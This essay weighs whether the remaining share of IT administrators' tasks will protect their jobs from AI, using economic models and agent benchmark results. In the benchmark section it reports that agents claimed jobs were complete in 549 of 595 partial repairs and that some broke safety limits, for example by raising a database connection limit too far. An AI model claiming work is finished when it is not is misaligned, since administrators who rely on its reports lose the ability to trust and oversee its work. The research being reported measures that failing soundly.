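Another reason is that doing one task can make a person better at the next. The economist Philip Trammell gives a programming example, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026). A programmer spends half her time writing code and half debugging it, until AI takes over the writing. If she debugs unfamiliar code as fast as her own, she saves half her time. If she is 80 percent as fast, debugging takes 62.5 percent of her old working day, so she saves 37.5 percent. At half the speed, debugging fills the whole day and she saves nothing. Trammell says a paper by Shen and Tamkin found roughly this effect. Similarly, an administrator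 can probably fix a network faster if she set it up herself.

The third is that employers can't always tell who caused a result. The AI agent changes a firewall rule on Monday, the administrator changes another on Tuesday, and the website goes down on Wednesday. Each change may have been harmless on its own. If one person is responsible for the firewall, the company at least knows whom to ask.

There is good reason to doubt that these traits will hold bundles together for long. Splitting a job is difficult mostly because it requires coordination, which AI can reduce. Much of the work of passing a ticket from one person to another is explaining what has already happened, and a model can summarise the history in seconds. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that AI which only reduces this loss of context can change how tasks are divided among jobs without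 automating any of them. He also finds that a strong bundle can protect the top job while the less expert role disappears. In an IT department, the senior administrator might keep her bundle and, with AI's help, take over the junior technician's work.

Handover costs can even lead a company to give AI a task that a person does better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which AI can run several neighbouring steps as a chain. Setting up an account for a new employee, for example, might involve reading the request, checking that a manager approved it, creating the account, granting access and notifying the employee. Suppose a person is slightly better than AI at checking the approval. To use her, the company has to stop the process after the first step, wait for her to read the request and check the approval, and then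 restart it. If that costs more than the AI's extra mistakes, the company will give the AI all five steps. Demirer and colleagues find in existing data that, as they would expect, AI is more likely to perform a step when it also performs the neighbouring ones.

Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* also shows that automating the first few tasks in a closely related cluster may add little output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the others. Automating the rest adds much more, since nobody needs the practice any longer. For example, a programmer gains little from AI while she still has to debug the code it writes. She gains a lot once it can debug as well, though by then it isn't clear what work she would have left. Several years of small effects would therefore be weak evidence that the human remainder is permanent.

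Coy reports Garicano's own warning that messy work is safe from automation only when it is also intellectually difficult. Visitors to a front desk want different things, but a kiosk can still replace the receptionist. First-line IT support is similarly messy, and much of it is easy.

### Someone to decide, and someone to blame

Suppose a security update requires restarting the payroll server. The security team wants it done tonight, but finance wants no interruptions until everyone has been paid on Friday. Both requests are reasonable. An AI system can estimate the risk of waiting and the consequences of a late payroll, but a person has to decide which request to refuse.

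Garicano's essay gives the example of a building contract that sets a completion date but doesn't say what to do when the electrician and the plumber both need the same wall on the same day. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore called the authority to settle such matters residual decision rights. Garicano argues that whoever holds these rights must be someone people can sue, fire or publicly blame. He also argues that colleagues accept an unwelcome decision more easily from someone with something to lose, and an AI system has no job to lose. He concedes that AI could in principle acquire this kind of standing, but the courts, company registers and professional licences that support human authority took centuries to build.

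This reason depends the least of the four on what AI can do, so progress in AI doesn't directly weaken it. But it protects few people in IT. In many companies the manager, not the administrator, decides when the payroll system goes down, and one manager can settle disputes whether the department has three people or thirty.

Responsibility for routine work is different because it seems to require checking, which takes time. If the administrator answers for the 190 tickets the agent closes each day and spends two minutes checking each one, she needs 380 minutes, or more than six hours. Those tickets took 950 minutes by hand, so checking them takes 40 percent as long as doing the work. She could sign off without checking, but that would only give the company someone to blame and wouldn't prevent any mistakes.

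Bainbridge had noticed that if a company installs a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than the operator, the operator can't judge whether each decision is right. She can check only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called judging every decision "an impossible task". After about half an hour, even a motivated person can't keep watching a screen on which little happens. A law could still require a person to sign off, and the job would then exist whether or not that person was useful.

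### The O-ring model

The four reasons concern whether people keep some tasks. Amodei also claimed that the tasks they keep become more valuable, and economists have long argued that automation can have this effect. In *The history and future of workplace automation*, David Autor complained that journalists and even experts exaggerate how far machines replace labour and ignore how far they raise its value. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) gives a precise account of how automation could make the remaining tasks within a single job more valuable.

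The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used the disaster to describe production in which one bad part ruins the whole. In the O-ring model, the qualities of all the tasks multiply. A worker does $n$ tasks with qualities $q_1$ to $q_n$, and her output is

$$Y = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

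In Imas's model, a worker's output is the product of the qualities of her tasks, so if any quality is zero, the output is zero. The quality of each task is the time she spends on it multiplied by her productivity $a$, or $q_s = a h_s$, and her hours add up to a fixed total $h$. She produces the most when she divides her hours evenly. If $a = 1$, spending one hour on each of two tasks gives $1 \times 1 = 1$, while spending an hour and a half on one and half an hour on the other gives $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$.

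Now her employer rents machines that do $k$ of the tasks at quality $\theta$. She divides her hours among the $n-k$ tasks that remain, and output becomes

$$Y_k = \theta^k \left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

The machines contribute the first part, and she contributes the second, which grows because she has more time for each task. Gans and Goldfarb call this gain the focus mechanism.

Take ten tasks in a ten-hour day, with $a$ equal to 1. Before automation each task gets an hour and has quality 1, so output is 1. If machines take over nine, the last task gets all ten hours and reaches quality 10. Output is now $10 \times \theta^9$, which is higher than before if

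$$10 \times \theta^9 > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad \theta > 10^{-1/9} \approx 0.77$$

So output rises even if the machines are almost a quarter worse than she was at nine of her ten tasks. If they are just as good, output rises tenfold, which matches Amodei's figure.

In this model, automating the rest of a job also makes the last task much harder to automate. If a machine did that task, its quality would replace her 10 in the multiplication. Ignoring costs, the machine has to reach quality 10 to match her, up from 1 before the other tasks were automated.

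Other numbers of automated tasks give stranger results:

| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Output if θ = 1 | Output if θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 39.1 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 10 | none | 1 | 0.03 |

When the machines are as good as she was, output peaks with six tasks automated and then falls. An employer who followed the model and ignored costs would leave her four of the ten tasks, a much larger remainder than anyone in this debate claims. With machine quality at 0.7, automating six tasks more than quadruples output, but automating nine sharply reduces it.

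Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way, because the scores add up tasks one at a time. They also find that employers may automate tasks in packages, since automating one task changes the gain from automating the next. One commenter on Imas's essay was more pessimistic, suggesting that firms might wait until automating one last task would save them the whole wage, and then automate it. The worker would become more and more valuable until that point, then suddenly lose her value to the firm.

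### Where the focus mechanism fades

The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that quality keeps rising in proportion to time. Under that assumption, if the worker in the example worked twenty hours instead of ten, without any machines, each of her ten tasks would double in quality and her output would rise 1,024-fold, a gain no IT department has ever got from overtime.

The table below repeats the calculation with less generous assumptions. It keeps nine tasks automated and changes only how much ten hours can improve the last one. The middle column is also the quality a machine would need to replace her on that task.

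| Assumption about the last task | Its quality after ten hours | θ above which output rises |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises in proportion to time | 10 | 0.77 |
| She is half as productive without the other tasks | 5 | 0.84 |
| Quality rises with the square root of time | 3.2 | 0.88 |
| Quality cannot exceed 2 | 2 | 0.93 |
| Quality cannot exceed 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row is Trammell's debugging problem, in which losing some tasks makes a worker worse at the others. In the last row, the focus mechanism is gone. Nine of the worker's ten hours add nothing, so her employer will either give her the last task for nine more jobs or employ fewer people. Productivity can still rise tenfold, but the gain now comes from more output of the same quality, so there has to be demand for that output.

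Cost matters too. Suppose that customers value ten ordinary results as much as one result of quality 10, and that each machine costs $r$ per task. An employer can pay the worker's wage $w$ plus nine machines, or run the fully automated process ten times, which takes a hundred. With machines at quality 1, keeping her is cheaper only if

$$w + 9r < 100r, \quad \text{or} \quad w < 91r$$

If a machine task costs a dollar, the worker is worth keeping at any wage up to $91 a day. Software is cheap to copy, so that cost could fall a long way. She is safer if customers can't substitute quantity for quality, as when a company needs one good security plan and ten mediocre ones won't do.

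*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) gives a rough idea of how good the machines are, based on thousands of evaluations by workers of AI output on tasks from their own fields. About 50 percent of the responses were usable without edits and at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent were better than an average worker's. Each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a person lowered the odds of reaching average quality by a little under a quarter. These figures are shares of responses, so they can't be used as $\theta$, but they can illustrate how quickly the chance of success falls when several tasks must all go well. If each of nine tasks independently has an even chance of reaching average quality, all nine reach it about once in 500 attempts. Someone would catch the failures and redo them, which would use up some of the time that was supposed to go into focus. The figures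 date from April 2026 at the latest, so current models presumably do better.

The model also relies on the assumption that workers put freed time into the remaining tasks. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) shows that they may instead work less hard as AI improves. If the AI is unreliable and workers' effort falls enough, a more capable system can result in lower total productivity than a less capable one. The result is theoretical and holds only for some kinds of production, but it is plausible because people sometimes skim long automated reports.

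IT work fits the O-ring model when one badly done task spoils the rest and extra time improves the remaining work. Network security meets both conditions. A careful plan does little good if someone forgets to close a former employee's account, and an administrator with a free week can find weaknesses that she would miss in an afternoon. Moving a company to a new system also fits, because one overlooked connection can stop the whole business and more rehearsal makes that less likely. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault fits only until the administrator finds the cause.

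Recovering a failed server fits the model only partly. Every step has to work, so the qualities of the steps multiply, but a restored file is either correct or incorrect. Watching an AI agent for mistakes fits badly because, given Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention, ten hours of watching may be little better than one.

Most help-desk work barely fits this pattern. One badly handled ticket out of 200 doesn't spoil the others, and nobody benefits from a password reset done exceptionally well. If the agent closes 190 of those tickets and the company keeps all its technicians, they will have about three hours for each of the ten hard ones, which used to take ninety minutes. The extra ninety minutes add nothing once the fault is fixed.

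## The case that a human remainder will not save the jobs

A help desk whose AI agent closes 190 of 200 daily tickets still needs people for the other ten, but fewer than before. Most people who doubt that a human remainder will protect workers accept that such tickets exist. They question how many people the tickets will employ, how soon AI will be able to close them too, and what the work will pay.

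### Fewer people for the same work

Suppose AI takes over 90 percent of the work in some service, so each unit of the service needs a tenth of the labour it used to. If customers bought no more than before, nine in ten workers would have nothing to do. But the service also gets cheaper, so customers may buy more of it, and how much more depends on the demand elasticity, $e$. If labour is the only cost and sellers pass on the whole saving, the price also falls to a tenth, and the quantity sold rises by a factor of $0.1^{-e}$. Employment, as a share of its old level, is then

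$$0.1 \times 0.1^{-e} = 0.1^{1-e}$$

At an elasticity of 0.5, about 32 percent of the jobs remain. At 1, the extra sales exactly offset the saved labour, so all the jobs remain. At 1.5, the number of jobs roughly triples.

This is too optimistic about IT administration, because a company also pays for servers, licences and network equipment, which don't get cheaper when an AI agent resets passwords. If labour is half of the cost, cutting labour costs to a tenth lowers the price only to $0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55$ of its old level, and employment becomes $0.1 \times 0.55^{-e}$.

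| Demand elasticity | Jobs left if labour is the whole cost | Jobs left if labour is half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 13% |
| 1 | 100% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 316% | 25% |
| 2 | 1,000% | 33% |

To keep all the jobs in the right-hand column, sales would have to rise tenfold after a 45 percent price cut, which requires an elasticity of about 3.9. If AI does 95 percent of the work instead of 90, the required elasticity rises to about 4.6. This assumes the AI is free, and any charge for it would raise the required elasticity further.

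Today's productivity gains are much smaller. Most experiments in real workplaces have found gains of 15 to 30 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With a 30 percent gain and labour at half the cost, the threshold elasticity is only about 2.1, and even at an elasticity of 0.5, 82 percent of jobs remain. *The Bottom Rung*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, suggests that employers so far want more human labour when AI assists it, much as Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. That may be right, but it is weak evidence of what a tenfold gain would do.

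Elasticity also changes as a product gets cheaper. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, estimated it for three American industries, each over roughly a century or longer:

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen's explanation is that people value different uses of a product differently. Someone who can barely afford cloth buys a first set of clothes. When cloth gets cheaper, she buys more clothes and eventually curtains, but once she has all she wants of both, further price cuts barely increase what she buys. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold and consumption rose 100-fold, so the industry needed about three times as much labour. In the twentieth century, productivity kept rising but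 demand no longer kept up, so the jobs disappeared.

A service could go through both phases within a few years if AI improves quickly. For example, if labour is the whole cost, and demand elasticity is 1.5 until the labour per unit has halved and 0.5 after that, employment first rises by 41 percent. That would give people in the occupation good reason to feel safe, but by the time the labour per unit has fallen to a tenth of its original level, employment is 37 percent below where it started.

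### What companies would do with cheaper administration

Companies buy IT administration as an overhead, so that their accountants and salespeople have working computers. They don't buy more password resets when the price drops.

Suppose administration makes up 2 percent of a company's costs and AI cuts that by nine tenths. The company's total costs fall by 1.8 percent. If it passes the saving on to customers who are quite sensitive to price, with an elasticity of 3, its sales rise by a little under 6 percent. If the company needs administration in proportion to its sales, it keeps just under 11 percent of its administrators. The elasticity of demand for the company's products hardly matters here because administration is such a small part of their cost.

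Companies could also buy more IT administration for each unit they sell, and many have reasons to. A firm of thirty people may have no administrator at all. A larger one may have backups that nobody has tried to restore, or a server from 2012 that staff are afraid to change. In VoxEU's *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment*, Bessen argues that industries with a lot of this kind of unmet demand are likely to gain jobs from automation.

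No published estimate of the elasticity seems to exist for IT administration itself. *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, by Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, is the closest study. It found that business demand was extremely inelastic for buying and renting servers, and modestly elastic for the public cloud, where companies rent computing over the internet. These figures concern machines rather than the people who run them, and a cloud provider does some of the administration itself. Still, if demand for administration resembled demand for the cloud, with an elasticity a little above 1, and labour were half of the cost, a tenfold saving in labour would leave roughly a fifth to a quarter of the jobs.

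The elasticity is probably below 1 for user support and may be above 1 for security and for setting up new systems. An average of 3.9 is hard to believe because most large companies already have someone to run their computers, whereas cars had elasticities that high when hardly anyone owned one.

A simulation of a labour market with AI workers supports the same conclusion. In *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), AI ends up doing about a third of the work whatever the elasticity. But unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, compared with 0.7 points at 4 and 0.3 at 8, because firms that can grow put the AI into new positions instead of replacing staff. At 1.5, about 60 percent of the lost employment comes from firms hiring less and the rest from layoffs. The sizes of these effects depend on an invented economy, but an IT department could easily shrink in the same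 way. If an administrator leaves and the company doesn't advertise the post, the job disappears without a layoff.

The usual reply is that new tasks will appear. The arithmetic assumes a fixed list of tasks, but administration has kept gaining new ones, and AI is already adding some. Someone has to decide which files an AI agent may open, and find out what it did when payroll data disappears. But if a quarter of the old jobs remain, new tasks would have to employ three times as many people as the old ones still do to keep total employment unchanged.

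Past experience gives this reply some support, since occupations with more new job titles have grown faster. But new tasks used to be safe from machines at first because nobody had yet written a program for them, whereas a general-purpose model can attempt a new task as soon as someone describes it. Economic models of full automation often leave out new tasks. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI might spread through the economy, automates a fixed set of tasks step by step, and its documentation lists the omission of possible new tasks among its limitations. It also covers only two extremes, in which displaced workers either all move smoothly to tasks that AI can't yet do or all leave the labour force for good.

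### When AI takes over the last task

So far AI has stopped at 90 percent of a job. If it automates more, the people who do the remaining work may be worse off than the earlier gains would lead them to expect.

*Automation, Partial and Full* (2022), by the economist Jakub Growiec of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, models a complex task made up of several steps. While machines do only some of the steps, they complement people, so adding machines increases the demand for people to do the rest. Once machines can do every step, they become substitutes for people and compete with them. In the model, workers' share of output tends to rise before this switch and fall after it.

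An example with invented prices shows why the change is so abrupt. A company earns $5 for each support ticket it closes. Machines do nine of the ten steps for $1 a ticket, and a technician does the last step for 100 tickets a day. She is worth up to $400 a day to the company. If the price of the machine steps falls to 50 cents, she is worth up to $450. Then the company gets a machine that can do the last step for 50 cents a ticket, so it has no reason to pay her more than $50 a day. Cheaper machines now reduce her value, and if the price of that step halves, she is worth at most $25 a day.

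Employers also have an unusually strong reason to automate that last step because, Imas argues, doing so saves them the whole wage. Suppose a company's only administrator earns $90,000 a year and has 20 tasks of equal length. Automating one task frees 5 percent of her time, which is useful, but the company still has to pay her full salary unless she agrees to shorter hours. Automating the last task, once the other 19 are automated, saves $90,000 a year. If connecting the software to the company's systems costs $60,000 per task, the last task may be the only one worth automating to cut payroll.

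A job with few tasks is at more risk for the same reason, and because AI has less to learn before it can do the whole job. Imas also notes that firms are more likely to automate when labour gets more expensive. This is a problem for workers who rely on the focus mechanism, because the mechanism raises the value of their remaining tasks and probably their wage, and a higher wage gives firms more reason to automate those tasks.

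This reasoning is weaker for large employers. A company with 100 administrators that automates one of their 20 tasks can manage with 95 people, if they can share the remaining tasks. Each further task it automates would remove about five more jobs, so the jobs would disappear gradually. Sudden losses are more plausible in small workplaces and in jobs that an employer can't easily divide.

Even if every task is automated, wages need not fall suddenly. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, compares two reasons why a worker's last task might still be done by a human. If nobody knows how to automate it, her wage includes a scarcity premium and drops at once when someone finds a method, because she has no other task to move to. If a method exists but computing power is too scarce to use on her task, firms automate it only when her wage has risen to the cost of the computing, so she has no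 premium to lose and her wage changes smoothly.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, thinks the present looks more like the sudden version, and compares the premium with what tradespeople earn now. Construction workers on data-centre projects make about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32 percent more than those on other sites, according to the hiring platform Skillit. A shortage of electricians during a building boom would explain the difference just as well. If the comparison holds, though, we can infer from high pay in the trades that nobody can automate the work yet, but not how long that will last.

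Gans is less sure whether wages rise or fall as full automation approaches. A worker's contribution may still be growing while her employer's alternative to her improves, which could leave her with less power to bargain for higher pay.

The main reply is that the last task may stay too expensive to automate for a long time. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo, that AI would cost orders of magnitude more than people for many tasks today. They cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation fell by 50 percent a year.

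A cost that halves every year falls about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty. The estimate can therefore only apply to work where a system costs vastly more than the labour it saves. In IT that might include faults specific to one company's old systems, but probably not password resets. Adoption costs also make sudden job losses more likely, because a large fixed cost gives an employer reason to wait and then automate a lot of work at once. A fifteen-year delay would take a 50-year-old administrator to about retirement age but leave a trainee at risk in mid-career.

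### Work that the economy could do without

Restrepo mainly asks what happens in the very long run if AI can do everything. He assumes that people will eventually know how to use a finite amount of computing power to do every kind of work, which is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the supply of computing power will grow without limit. This includes physical work, because he assumes that computers can control whatever machines it needs. A task that can be automated may still not be worth automating, since the computing power could be used for something else.

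He divides all work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if keeping its amount fixed would either stop the economy from growing indefinitely or make each extra unit of that work valuable without limit. Possible examples include producing energy, delivering goods, sheltering people and maintaining infrastructure. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow indefinitely while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. He suggests crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of academic economists as examples.

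In this model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. Suppose only people did electrical repairs. The number of electricians is limited, while everything that runs on computing keeps expanding, so repairs become scarcer relative to the rest. The value of one more repair rises until it exceeds the cost of the computing that could do it. At that point someone automates repairs, though electricians can keep working alongside the machines. Supplementary work never becomes that valuable, so some of it may stay entirely human.

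This human remainder is unusual because people keep the work that isn't worth using machines for. It also changes which jobs look safe. Wiring buildings and running networks would probably both be bottlenecks, because both help maintain infrastructure. First-line IT support resembles customer support, which might stay human. But Restrepo calls his examples illustrative, and which work is a bottleneck would depend on what people want in the future.

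Wages in this economy can't exceed the cost of the computing AI would need to do the same work. If AI would need $150 worth of computing to do an administrator's daily work, no employer will pay her more than $150 a day. People in supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than this ceiling, because otherwise employers would save money by automating it. The value of a unit of computing becomes constant in the long run, so the ceiling stops rising, however rich the economy becomes.

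Labour's share of income then shrinks towards zero. If all work is a bottleneck, output is proportional to the total of machine computing, $Q$, and the amount of computing that would be needed to replace all human work, $H$. Workers receive

$$\frac{H}{Q + H}$$

of the total. When $Q$ equals $H$, labour gets half of all income. When $Q$ is nine times $H$, it gets 10 percent, and when $Q$ is 99 times $H$, 1 percent. Between the first case and the last, output grows fifty-fold and the total wage bill doesn't change.

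That could be far in the future. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second, and that all the world's computers together can perform $10^{21}$. On those estimates, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the computers' capacity. This is only a rough guide to $H$, because a program might do a person's work with much less computing than a brain uses. That would make labour's share fall sooner and lower the ceiling on wages.

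Restrepo also shows that total wages in the model end up at least as high as they were before AGI. Suppose one worker in a hundred moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, earning their old wages. If those wages were more than the workers added to output in the AI economy, the move would raise total output, and an efficient economy would already have made it. But the result covers only the sum of all wages, so an administrator could lose most of her pay while other people's wages rose by more. The argument also assumes that computing and labour are the only scarce things. If workers in the zone also need land and electricity, they have to outbid the data centres for them.

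Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would gain. The proof starts from an economy with no AI automation, and they think it is unclear whether moving from today's partial automation to full automation would also help workers. They add that wages have historically fallen when automation took workers' most expert tasks. They also worry that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their labour is worth.

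They also question whether the supply of computing is unlimited. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018, although AI chips kept improving for longer. They suggest that some abilities might need many orders of magnitude more computing, citing the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI score at the time was 16 percent and the human average was 62 percent. AI systems have since passed the human average on that test.

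They also strengthen Restrepo's conclusion by arguing that the economy can grow without limit even if some work is never automated, as long as enough other work is. Professional sport, for example, may by its nature need humans, because spectators care about human struggle. But a few permanently human occupations wouldn't prevent labour's share of income from collapsing.

### Upkeep that never ends

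Restrepo assumes that once people know how to automate a task, they keep that knowledge. In *No Last Mile*, Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) instead assume that AI systems get steadily worse at their work as the world changes, unless people maintain them. People have to test the systems, judge their answers, handle exceptions and update the rules.

They describe three sources of decay, and an IT department would face all of them. A vendor might release a new version of its model, and a check that used to catch wrongly granted access could stop working. Staff might start asking for help with a program that didn't exist last year. The company might stop letting contractors use their own laptops, which would make answers based on the old policy wrong.

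In the model's steady state, the share of all labour that goes into this upkeep is

$$s = \frac{\gamma \delta}{\gamma \delta + (1-\alpha)(r + \delta)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the fraction of the systems' capability that decays each year, $\gamma$ is the percentage by which productivity rises when capability rises by one percent, $\alpha$ is capital's share in production, and $r$ is the interest rate used to discount future gains. The share is above zero whenever $\delta$ is, which is what the title means. With values from the middle of Ansari and colleagues' ranges ($\gamma = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.165$, $\alpha = 0.365$ and $r = 0.04$), it is about 6 percent. Across 200,000 random draws from those ranges, 95 percent of the results lay between 2.6 and 9.3 percent.

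The model's 6 percent is the share of the whole workforce that does upkeep, so it doesn't support the claim that the last 5 to 10 percent of every job stays human. An IT department could hand its upkeep to an outside firm and have none of this work left. The model also fixes the total amount of labour and divides all of it between upkeep and ordinary production, which means it assumes that the other 94 percent of workers have jobs in production. It therefore can't show that upkeep would replace jobs lost elsewhere.

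Faster change wouldn't add much work either. If the systems lost all their capability every year ($\delta = 1$), the share would rise only from 6 to 7 percent. The model also predicts high pay for people with rare expertise, while simple checks would pay close to the worldwide rate for general labour. A senior network engineer might be well paid for judging an AI agent's security decisions, but a former help-desk technician who labels tickets would be competing with people everywhere.

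Ansari and colleagues may also have a commercial interest in the result, since they refer to "our platform data" on contracts and hourly rates for such work. They assume a range for $\gamma$ that they call conservative. Extending its upper end from 0.08 to 0.12 would raise the average share to about 8 percent.

Most of the disagreement with Restrepo is about who can do the upkeep. Ansari and colleagues assume that only people can. Decay alone doesn't guarantee work for people, because another AI system could detect that a check has stopped working and write a new one. It would have more trouble detecting that managers had changed their minds about contractors' laptops unless somebody told it.

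The formula doesn't include how productive people are at upkeep. If AI tools made every maintenance worker ten times as productive, upkeep would still take 6 percent of labour, because the economy would use the gain to build more capability instead of releasing workers. If AI could do the upkeep without them, the formula would no longer apply, and these workers would be in the same position as the technician whose last step a machine can now do for 50 cents.

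## How much of an IT administrator's work AI can do now

AI doesn't yet do 90 percent of the work in IT administration, although the arguments about the last 10 percent of a job assume that it does. On one of the more realistic tests of repairing broken systems, the best AI agent succeeds a little under two thirds of the time. An agent is an AI model that operates software by itself, running commands and reading the results until it judges that it has finished.

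O*NET OnLine lists 20 tasks for network and systems administrators, from backing up data and planning network security to training users and dealing with vendors. One of the 17 core tasks is still loading tapes, disks and printer paper. Few administrators spend much of their week on this work now, because automation reached the occupation long before AI agents did.

### What scripts and the cloud had already removed

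For decades administrators have written scripts, short programs that repeat a sequence of commands, to copy the day's files overnight or install the same update on 200 laptops. A script does only what its author wrote, so when something unexpected happens, such as the disk filling up, the script fails and the administrator has to fix the problem.

Virtual machines removed much of the physical work. A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software and stored as a set of files, so one physical server can run dozens of them. If the hardware fails, another server can start a copy. An administrator can also save a machine's state before an update and restore it if the update goes wrong, which is much quicker than reinstalling everything.

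Companies that rent cloud servers don't replace disks, because the provider does it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that some of an administrator's tasks now go to companies that sell network management as a service. Others go to software developers who work in DevOps, a practice in which the people who write a program also help run it.

Giving a task to a developer isn't the same as automating it, though, and some of what looks like automation is a change of job title. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes John Rofrano of IBM, who sees advertisements for DevOps engineers that describe essentially a systems administrator's job with some automation work added.

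Well-run companies had already automated much of an IT administrator's routine work before AI agents existed. A company that never automated its backups could gain a lot from an agent, but a script could have provided most of that gain twenty years ago.

### Tests on broken systems

Most published tests concern site reliability engineering, the work of keeping a large online service running. Both this job and an IT administrator's involve diagnosing faults, but site reliability engineers work on bigger and newer systems than a typical office network. These systems usually run on Kubernetes, software that spreads a program over many machines and restarts the parts that fail.

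Some of these tests are lenient about what counts as a repair. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent passes a repair task in AIOpsLab, which has 48 tasks, if every service is running afterwards, and in IBM's ITBench if the alert clears. If a program slowly uses up a server's memory, a restart would pass both tests, even though the server would fail again the next day.

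A newer version, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), covers only diagnosis, which means naming the components that caused a failure. Leading models scored below 50 percent when it came out in May 2026, but AI companies have released much stronger models since. Scores are higher on SREGym, which has 90 tasks and lets agents change a live system. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best SREGym results are 72.6 percent for diagnosis and 78.5 percent for repair. Repair scores may be higher because undoing a recent change can fix a failure even if nobody knows what was wrong with the change.

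Fu and colleagues set a stricter test. They broke an online shop, a program for managing a company's operations, and a workplace chat system they had built themselves in a total of 20 ways. Each agent had an hour and limited permissions. To pass, it had to get the service working normally while traffic continued, and the repair had to survive a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault. The agent also had to leave protected data intact and change nothing outside its remit.

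In 3,000 attempts by ten models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, 64.3 percent, at its second-highest effort setting. On average across all settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 percent, and xAI's Grok 4.7 passed 26 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

The agents usually took a correct step within minutes. In 55 percent of attempts they took every step of the reference solution, but 41 percent of those attempts still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, often because it had fixed the cause but not the damage, such as duplicated records. Nearly all the others failed a safety check. For example, some agents set a limit on database connections correctly and then raised it too far.

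Agents made only part of the repair in 595 attempts at tasks with more than one fault, and they declared the job complete in 549 of those attempts. So an agent's report that it has fixed a server is weak evidence that the server works. Letting the models think for longer barely helped. For the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate was 39 percent at the lowest setting and 44 percent at the highest, which cost 2.3 times as much.

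Real IT departments also have to deal with several faults at once. Tian and colleagues injected about sixty faults into a running service over an hour, so that around six were active at a time. They called on the agent every two minutes. Each fault lasted four to twelve minutes, and the agent earned a third of the credit for linking it to the right alerts, a third for naming the cause, and a third for repairing it before it disappeared. The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100, and no method repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults. A set of fixed rules with no language model came second, with 33.5.

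With one of the two models in the study, four agent methods left users with roughly 25 to 50 percent more failed or slow requests than if nobody had intervened. Tian and colleagues used cheap models and spent less than $8 a run, so stronger models would probably do better. A human administrator with six simultaneous faults and a few minutes for each might not repair many either.

Few tests compare AI with human administrators. In one, DBA-Bench by Fu and colleagues, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent of the faults in live databases, while the best automated method safely repaired 17.9 percent. The test dates from July 2026, and the researchers' choice of models may explain part of the gap, but the gap is too wide to dismiss.

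Price isn't what holds the agents back. An attempt with GPT-6 Astra cost $3.28 on average, while the median administrator earns $46.54 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Suppose a fault takes her an hour to repair and an agent's work takes her 15 minutes to check, and she does the whole job herself whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost of each fault is

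$$3.28 + 11.64 + 46.54(1-p)$$

At a success rate of 59 percent, this comes to $34.00, only 27 percent less than she costs without the agent. At 95 percent it comes to $17.25, a saving of 63 percent, and most of the remaining cost is her checking. The times are invented, and the calculation leaves out failed repairs that cause new damage. Including them would reduce the savings.

### The job, task by task

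The table below covers ten parts of the job. O*NET OnLine lists recommending changes but not approving them, which somebody also has to do.

| Task | What older tools do | What AI agents add | What is left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watch servers and send alerts | Group related alerts and suggest a cause | Deciding which problem matters most |
| Installing updates | Install them by script and undo them if they fail | Read the release notes and test the update on a copy | Choosing when to interrupt work; old systems with no copy to test on |
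| Accounts and access | Create and close accounts from a personnel list | Handle requests written in ordinary language | Unusual requests, and limits on the agents themselves |
| Backups | Run on a schedule | Investigate failures and rehearse restores | Deciding how much data the company can afford to lose |
| Diagnosing faults | Restart whatever has stopped | Find and repair many single faults | Several faults at once; checking that repairs last |
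| Capacity planning | Add cloud servers when traffic rises | Forecast demand and compare prices | Knowing about a merger before it shows up in the data |
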